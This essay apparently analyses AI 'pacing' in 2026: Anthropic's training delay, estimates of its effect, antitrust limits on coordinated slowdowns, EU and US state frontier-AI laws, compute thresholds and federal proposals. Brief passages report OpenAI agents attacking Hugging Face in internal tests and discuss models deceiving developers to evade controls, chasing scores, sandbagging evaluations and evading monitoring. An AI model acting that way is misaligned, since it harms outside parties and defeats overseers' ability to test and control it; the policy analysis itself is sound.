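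Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) contrasts these releases with Anthropic's delay, and quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The releases show that Hassabis's endorsement did not stop Google from releasing new models, but all four came out before Amodei published his essay, so they aren't evidence that Google took advantage of the delay. Anthropic and OpenAI also released new models that month.

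Release dates are a poor measure of how fast a company is developing AI, because it can sell several models based on one pretraining run, or hold a finished model back while it works on the next. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count a delayed release as pacing, because the delay does not slow the growth of capabilities. By this standard, Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait count as pacing, but its hold on general releases does not.

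### Why six weeks might amount to three days

Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project used their model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the training delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

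The estimate is low because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its other research continues. During the six weeks, its researchers and the AI models that help them can keep running experiments and finding better training methods to use when pretraining starts in January. Anthropic mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers if it had arrived six weeks earlier.

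A calculation much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model shows how this works. Suppose the new model would speed up research by a fraction b compared with the model before it. A delay of D days then sets research back by

D × b/(1 + b)

days. With D at 42, a model that would speed up research by 6% gives a setback of a little over two days. If the model would speed up research by 50%, the setback is 14 days, and if it would double the speed, 21 days. Stopping all research for the six weeks would cost the full 42 days.

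The delay would also matter more if the next model were itself the dangerous one, because its pretraining date would directly affect when the danger arrived. How likely this is depends partly on how much of a model's capability comes from pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's figures that nearly all its progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training. A six-week delay in pretraining would have made little difference in those years. Pretraining has since improved rapidly at OpenAI, and if the same is true at Anthropic, a delay now slows progress more than it would have then.

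Competition could reduce the effect further. If OpenAI or Google reached a dangerous capability first, a delay at Anthropic would not postpone the world's first encounter with it. But if the delay led rivals to slow down too, the effect could be far larger than in the model.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race. But if Lifland's estimate is right, the delay shortens Anthropic's technical lead by only a few days, so both the sacrifice and the benefit are smaller than they sound. The commercial cost could still be larger, since customers may have to wait weeks longer for the next model. The estimate also measures only how long the danger is postponed. Six weeks spent protecting model weights could prevent a theft even if the next dangerous capability arrived no later.

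The 14-day wait does better in the model because it applies to every new frontier AI system. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence (ASI) arrives. Lifland had estimated the effect on two earlier milestones.

| Wait before using each new model for research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
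|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

These are medians, and Lifland stresses that his are highly uncertain. For the longer wait, he generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. The delays can be longer than a single wait because each wait also holds up the research that leads to the next model. They are still fairly short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

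Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Neither of Anthropic's measures would provide nearly that much time, and even the 60-day wait would provide only about four months. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to about 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revises that figure to 85 and says the driver should stop. Lifland also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. But he welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it lets Anthropic practise a method that it could extend.

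### Can outsiders tell whether Anthropic slowed down?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the most detailed case for doubting the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Amodei published his essay 11 days after the shares began trading. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in early November, so the delay did not hold up anything it was selling that autumn. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but an index provider was adding them to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

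The same article gives some of the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on October 26, that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision before the listing, though it could have chosen when to publicise it.

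We cannot tell from the prospectus how firm the original date was. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay, and that Anthropic would lose public trust for very little gain. Coxon's resignation makes the first reply more convincing, since he gave up valuable shares to criticise the company. Another reader pointed to other sacrifices in Amodei's essay, such as moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

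Checking the 14-day wait is harder, because somebody has to decide which research counts as safety work. A better way to make a model follow instructions, for example, could make it both safer and more useful. At present Anthropic itself decides which research counts.

Embedded evaluators could resolve many of these doubts. With an employee's access, they could compare the delay with internal schedules, see which models researchers were using, and judge whether the exempt projects concerned safety. Outsiders would still depend on what the evaluators were allowed to publish.

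There is also evidence that Anthropic has made a larger sacrifice. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held Claude Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic gave those four months much less publicity than the later six weeks. If the estimate is roughly right, a leading company can give up a significant part of its lead when it thinks a model is dangerous.

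### Why an agreement to slow down might be illegal

A company that slows down alone breaks no competition law, but rivals that agree to slow down together risk breaking it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons.

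Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a court could see a joint pause as a promise by competitors not to develop or sell better products, which looks like a limit on output. He considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a company stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. It notifies its rivals, which stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the scheme works:

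- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure, there is little risk because there is no agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failure would still restrict its rivals' output.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, they risk automatic condemnation.

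Judging by the race models, companies need firm commitments and a way to detect cheating, but both would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A limit on perplexity, the measure OpenAI published in November, would raise the same difficulty, because companies that promised one another not to train beyond it would be agreeing to hold back better products. Altman hopes the field can agree on common limits of this kind, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think one would help, though less than other ways of pacing.

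Safety might not be a defence under antitrust law. An association of engineers once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic to a safety argument about AI, since a catastrophe would harm people who had no part in any transaction. Felstead doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court, because losing could mean paying three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decline to.

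On September 18, some AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), according to the Associated Press. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives praising the same idea is weak evidence of one. But the suit shows that even talking about slowing down can bring legal costs.

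Two weeks earlier, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI had urged the companies to coordinate the pace of development, which the subscribers now call unlawful. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that such coordinated efforts were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe".

### Do the companies need a waiver?

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, answered that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He feared that the companies wanted to protect themselves from new competitors, though he was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express'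 *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, although they think companies can hold properly structured safety talks.

Altman said that safety work doesn't have to wait for a waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. This doesn't show that Amodei was wrong to ask for a waiver, because Lehane was talking only about safety discussions. Rivals can share details of a security flaw without agreeing on how fast to build models. Amodei's second step includes limits on the rate of progress, which carry a much greater legal risk.

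Antitrust officials have mostly taken Altman's side. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, invited companies to discuss their concerns. A 2014 federal policy statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, but it does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the speed of development or the timing of releases.

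In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether the law should specially protect companies that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety's sake. Most of those who answered in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could help even when cooperation is probably legal. Just Security notes that company lawyers are often too unsure of the law to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies, even about security flaws that affect them all.

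Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Mondaq advises them to keep the plan narrow, share little commercially sensitive information and continue making their own decisions. This is sensible for sharing research, but it would rule out a binding agreement on pace, because companies would have to give up some of their freedom to decide.

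An official promise not to prosecute would also leave private plaintiffs free to sue, as the subscribers have done. An exemption passed by Congress could protect the companies more fully. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that existing law gives joint research only partial protection. It adds that companies would have to consider their duties to shareholders, which now apply to Anthropic as a listed company.

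Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to order developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities. Companies that obeyed such a law would not be conspiring, and the less willing ones would have to slow down too. In June, he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

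## What can law make developers do, and what has it done so far?

Laws on frontier AI have so far required much less of developers than halting when their models reach specified capabilities. The table lists the main legal tools, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What the developer must do | How it changes the developer's incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety policy and test results | Customers, staff and investors can see weak plans, and breaking a published promise becomes riskier |
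| Incident reporting | Tell officials about serious accidents | Hiding an accident becomes an offence |
| Independent audit | Let outsiders check its conduct | Writing a good policy and ignoring it becomes harder |
| Liability | Pay for harm caused by carelessness | Accidents cost more, if victims can prove fault and the company can pay |
| Licensing | Get approval before releasing a model | Rushing a model that would fail the tests gains nothing |
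| Speed limit | Wait before using a new model to build the next | Being first is worth less, for every company at once |
| Ban | Not build the system at all | Only secret or foreign development remains |

The first four tools leave the decision to release a model with the developer, while licensing gives it to an official. The tools depend on one another, since an auditor needs a written policy to check and a licensing official needs tests that people trust. Their order is only a rough guide to their effect, because a licence that officials grant to everyone would achieve less than liability that courts apply strictly.

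### What European law requires

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2, 2025, companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market have had to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also test it for dangerous faults, reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model from theft.

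A code of practice gives companies one way to comply. Its deadlines for reporting incidents include two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still comply with the Act.

The European Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In May 2026, European lawmakers agreed to postpone separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening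 job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. They did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

The Act is stronger on paper than any of the American state laws because it includes the power to withdraw a model. But it largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, so the Act might not have covered the attack.

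### Three American states with one template

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three put the heaviest duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
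|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

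In California and Illinois, a developer must warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The central duty is to publish a framework that explains how the company looks for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. To qualify, the risk must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without real human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Large developers must also send officials regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and developers may not punish safety staff who report a serious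 danger.

From 2028, Illinois will require an outside auditor who has no financial interest in the developer and whose fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act, which mostly means having a framework and following it, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

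Illinois can also fine a company for breaking its own framework. This makes the company's promises enforceable, but it gives the company a reason to promise less. The main protection is that the company must publish and justify any important change to the framework within 30 days.

The definition of an incident leaves a large gap. In Illinois, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. Deception counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

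New York weakened its RAISE Act before it took effect. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation could have cost a developer $10 million and each later one $30 million, but the limits are now $1 million and $3 million. The governor pressed for the lower amounts, according to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, which calls the stakes "modest". But New York did create an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

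### Is a $1 million penalty large enough to matter?

A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that faces New York's heavier duties, takes in $1 million in about 17 and a half hours. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year. At that rate, it takes in $1 million in under 18 minutes. The maximum European fine for a company with $30 billion in annual revenue would be $900 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

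A state can penalize a company more than once if it breaks several rules, but this hardly changes the comparison. In the hypothetical race between two developers, rushing stopped being worthwhile only when the expected penalty reached about a quarter of the prize. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is about one eighty-thousandth of that.

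The state laws are therefore unlikely to deter a company that expects to win a race by breaking them. But a company's lawyers will usually insist on compliance even when the fine is small, because breaking the law could embarrass the company and alarm customers. Shareholders in a publicly traded company could also sue over a false statement about safety. These pressures help make a company publish accurate information, but they give it little reason to hold back a profitable model.

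Enforcement also depends on a few officials. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that each of the three laws lets only the state's attorney general seek civil penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits under their laws, while California lets covered employees sue over retaliation. An attorney general with little interest in AI, or too few experts, could leave a law unenforced.

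### What the laws have changed so far

There has been little time for enforcement. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months. Only California's law has been in force for most of a year.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with strong hacking abilities, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only for models that could also act independently for long periods. The accusation does not prove a violation, but the dispute shows that publishing a framework lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, and that vague wording gives the company a defence.

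So far, the law has most clearly changed what companies publish. Anthropic, for example, issued a framework to comply with California's law shortly before the law took effect. Anthropic and its main rivals already published safety policies voluntarily, so the law mainly made it harder for them to stop.

Companies gave other reasons for the costly delays of 2026, so those delays are not evidence that the new laws slowed anyone down. In June the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market, a much stronger intervention that did not rely on any of these state laws.

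### How does a law decide which models it covers?

Most laws on frontier AI use a compute threshold, because a company can estimate a model's compute before training starts. For the usual kind of language model, pretraining takes roughly

6 × N × D

calculations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) that it uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. A model that uses 500 billion parameters and trains on 33 trillion tokens needs about 10^26. The state laws also count the calculations in reinforcement learning and other later training.

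A fixed threshold weakens as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a capability that takes 10^26 calculations today will take

10^26 / 6^t

after t years. That is about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The law would then exempt models that are as capable as those it was written to cover.

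Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company used fewer than 10^26 calculations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, and considerably fewer for many of them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the figure includes later training as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov, a reader of that post, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26.

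Under Illinois's law, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the threshold, but it must publish reports only for new models that are also above the threshold. The law could therefore apply to Anthropic without requiring reports on most of the models it released in 2026.

Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, argues that a rule based only on a threshold of 10^26 training FLOPs misses some capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports his claim that such a rule left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Outsiders cannot easily check this because companies usually keep their training compute secret. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because Anthropic trains models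 more efficiently.

At a sixfold improvement each year, lowering the threshold to 10^25 makes up for only about 15 months of progress. The European Act already presumes that a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk. It is also more flexible, because the Commission can change the number or decide that a model below it poses systemic risk too. The problem with lowering the threshold every year is that it would eventually cover many small developers and universities.

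### Could a law measure capability instead?

Capability is closer to what lawmakers care about, but harder to measure. In November, Pachocki of OpenAI suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and other measurements. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. A legislature could turn such limits into law.

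Kaplan welcomes the publication of these figures but doubts that loss is enough on its own. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models (lower is better) with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
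|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. It would also have barely distinguished between Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss even though their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan also fears that companies would get around the limit, such as by relying more on reinforcement learning. That could make models less safe, because faulty training tasks can directly teach a model to chase scores. Among Anthropic's recent models, larger ones did better on automated tests for misalignment, where lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. This could mean limiting pretraining would remove one source of good behaviour, but larger models may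 also be better at recognising when they are being tested.

The capability index has a firmer connection to what models can do. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it uses a statistical method that places models and tests on one scale. In the version by Ho and colleagues, a model's expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1 and the model is two units above the test, it should score about 88%. By fitting the formula to many results at once, researchers can compare models that took different tests.

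The index still has no natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same increase in heat. This is a serious problem for a law that allows a set number of points of progress each year, but a law that applies above a fixed score doesn't need equal units, provided people agree on which models are above that score.

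But that line depends on having hard enough tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) warns that models are nearing the top of METR's set of software tasks, which researchers had used to show what AI could not yet do. Once models get nearly everything right, a test can't measure how much more they can do. A developer also learns a model's score only after training some version of it, and by then a thief could steal the weights. The score may also be too low, because a model might deliberately do badly.

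Compute is therefore probably best used as a first filter. The law could require companies to test any model above a fairly low compute threshold, and the results could determine what they must do next. Kaplan wants regulators to combine scores on broad tests with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and to track how much AI speeds up research. This would cost more than counting calculations, but regulators would be less likely to accidentally exempt a model trained with little compute.

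### Proposals for a federal law

The laws in force let a developer release a dangerous model if it files the right documents. The main exception is that European regulators can have a model withdrawn. In June 2026 Amodei proposed going further and regulating frontier models like airliners. Independent experts would test each model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the risk was unacceptable.

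His November essay extends the idea to models that a company uses only internally. Amodei gives five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies would assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
2. A government agency or licensed organisation would test models and could block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators inside each company would have access similar to an employee's.
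4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next. An agency could extend the wait.
5. Above certain levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek az emberi kontroll* (2026) adds that the fifth principle would apply even when officials had not identified an immediate danger. This principle is the most demanding of the five because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. It is also the hardest to write into law, because someone has to decide which safeguards are adequate, and today's alignment tests often cannot show whether they are.

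Anthropic already follows weaker versions of some of these principles. Since mid-October it has given six METR researchers access to new Claude models on terms similar to an employee's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Its own waiting period is 14 days, but Amodei thinks only a law can make every company comply.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Judging by Gould and Bostock's estimate, a wait of this length would give people time to examine each model, but the overall pace would still be fast.

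A speed limit also needs inspectors who can see how a company uses its computers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job, including its chip-hours and the model it uses. Auditors would then sort the work into capabilities research and everything else. In their example, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. They acknowledge that basic logs would not stop a determined cheat, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If so, officials could detect a large breach, but they could still miss small projects or capabilities research labeled as something else.

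Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence. They reject the idea of making it safer by slowing its arrival. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote in response to Amodei's essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The bill would also pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and prohibit systems with listed "precursor" traits, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

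The bill's main difficulty is defining the precursors. A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence might come too late, since nobody may be able to switch such a system off, so lawmakers have to prohibit something that comes earlier. A broad definition would ban useful products that people already rely on, while a narrow one would let a developer come very close to superintelligence without breaking the law. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That brings him closer to Amodei's fourth principle, though Amodei would slow the process and keep people involved rather than prohibit it.

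According to Portfolio, when Altman and Brockman called for limits, they also said that they would rather not build superintelligence at all than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier developer should make the same commitment. Their proposal, like Amodei's fifth principle, would require companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

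None of these proposals is close to becoming law. According to Punto Informatico, a law may be more likely when a Congress with a Democratic majority meets in January 2027, but President Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would require two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans.

### Should a federal law override the states?

In any federal bill, Congress will also have to decide what happens to state laws. Supporters of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, want one national standard so that companies don't have to follow fifty different ones. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, with no federal rules to replace the state ones, but they failed. The White House then issued an executive order against state AI laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that the order relied on lawsuits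 by the Justice Department and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of losing funding might discourage states from passing one.

The three state laws on frontier AI use the same thresholds and similar definitions, so a company can meet most of their requirements with one set of documents. This weakens the complaint about fifty different standards. Illinois's law also lets a developer comply by following a federal rule, if that rule is at least as strict and includes independent audits. Deadlines and audit requirements still differ between the laws, and the differences would grow if more states added their own rules.

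Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. He also opposes any weakening of liability, so a company that complied with the law could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He would let federal law override state law on content labels, deepfakes and child safety, but on frontier AI only in the narrowest areas that federal law already covers.

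The case against overriding state laws is strong as long as Congress has passed nothing, because without them American developers would have almost no binding duties on catastrophic risk. The case would be weaker if Congress passed something like Amodei's five principles, because a single agency with access to secret intelligence could test models better than fifty state offices, and conflicting orders about the same model could do harm. Even then, a federal minimum that states could exceed would protect the public if a later administration stopped enforcing the national rules.

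### Capture, delay and ignorance

Large companies may shape regulation to protect themselves. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control it. Le Pogam expects the leading companies to write the rules and then shut out competitors that cannot afford as many lawyers. Frazier (2026) likewise warns in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that high compliance costs and vague safety standards favour established companies.

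An audit that cost $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but less than 0.02% for one that earns $30 billion. To reduce this burden, the state laws exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from the heaviest duties, although Frazier reports that startups say they still face extra costs. Amodei's June proposal would also address part of Le Pogam's complaint by limiting the power to block a model to the four named dangers and adding protections against political favouritism.

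Companies can also use their influence to keep rules weak. According to the Daily Herald, Governor JB Pritzker said when he signed Illinois's law that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation. The risk of capture is a reason to prefer simple rules and public reports over giving officials wide discretion. It is a stronger argument against licensing than against disclosure, but it is not a good reason to leave the industry unregulated.

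Regulation can also delay benefits, as Amodei concedes, and the size of the loss depends on what a rule restricts. A licensing requirement can keep a useful model from customers for months. His proposed 60 to 90 day wait would restrict only the model's use in building the next one, so the company could still sell it. He also wants regulators to approve new drugs faster, since approval now typically takes seven to eight years. A patient could gain more from getting a drug a year sooner than they lose from a few months' delay in AI. But lawmakers could pass the restriction without speeding up drug approval.

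Officials often know less than the companies they regulate. Amodei acknowledges the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators lack the information to make complicated economic decisions well. Disclosure and embedded evaluators would give regulators some of that information. Licensed private testers could supply expertise that the government lacks, though those who depend on developers for work may hesitate to fail them. Governments can also hire their own experts, as Britain has done at its AI Security Institute.

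Even well-informed lawmakers can write rules that soon become obsolete. Amodei thinks detailed safety laws in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed useless paperwork and missed the most important dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency first. He refers to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. Frazier recommends sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. These clauses would force a review, but a deadlocked Congress could let a useful law lapse just when models became more dangerous.

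A better approach is to put lasting duties in the law and let an agency update the numbers, as the European Act does with its compute threshold and as New York's new office may be able to do. Illinois is slower, since its officials' first recommendations for changes aren't due until January 2029, two years after the law takes effect. By then, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations today could take less than a thirtieth of the compute. Giving an agency more freedom makes rules easier to update, but it also gives companies a stronger incentive to influence the agency. Publishing the reasons for each change would help the public notice such influence.

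Opponents also say that strict American rules would give China the lead, but ChinaTalk argues that the United States could probably regulate on its own and stay ahead.

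## Would China overtake the United States if American companies slowed down?

The argument against American companies slowing down alone is that they lead Chinese companies by only a matter of months. If they gave up more time than that, a Chinese company would have the most capable AI. This should trouble even people who care only about safety, because that company might take no more care than its rivals, and the world would then face much the same danger a little later. The Chinese government could also use the AI for surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and would have more bargaining power when countries negotiated rules for AI. The United States might never catch up, because the country with the best AI could use it to do the best AI research.

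Amodei accepts much of this argument. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's statement that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian states. Amodei writes that if American companies slow down by more than that lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

American officials usually make the simpler argument that the United States must stay ahead of China. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). On September 29, he predicted "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, IANS reports. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, said a moratorium would mean losing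 the competitive edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to answer for what they create, but also to stay ahead. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, cites Reuters for both remarks in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

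Sacks's conclusion holds only if Chinese progress would continue at the same speed whatever American companies did.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

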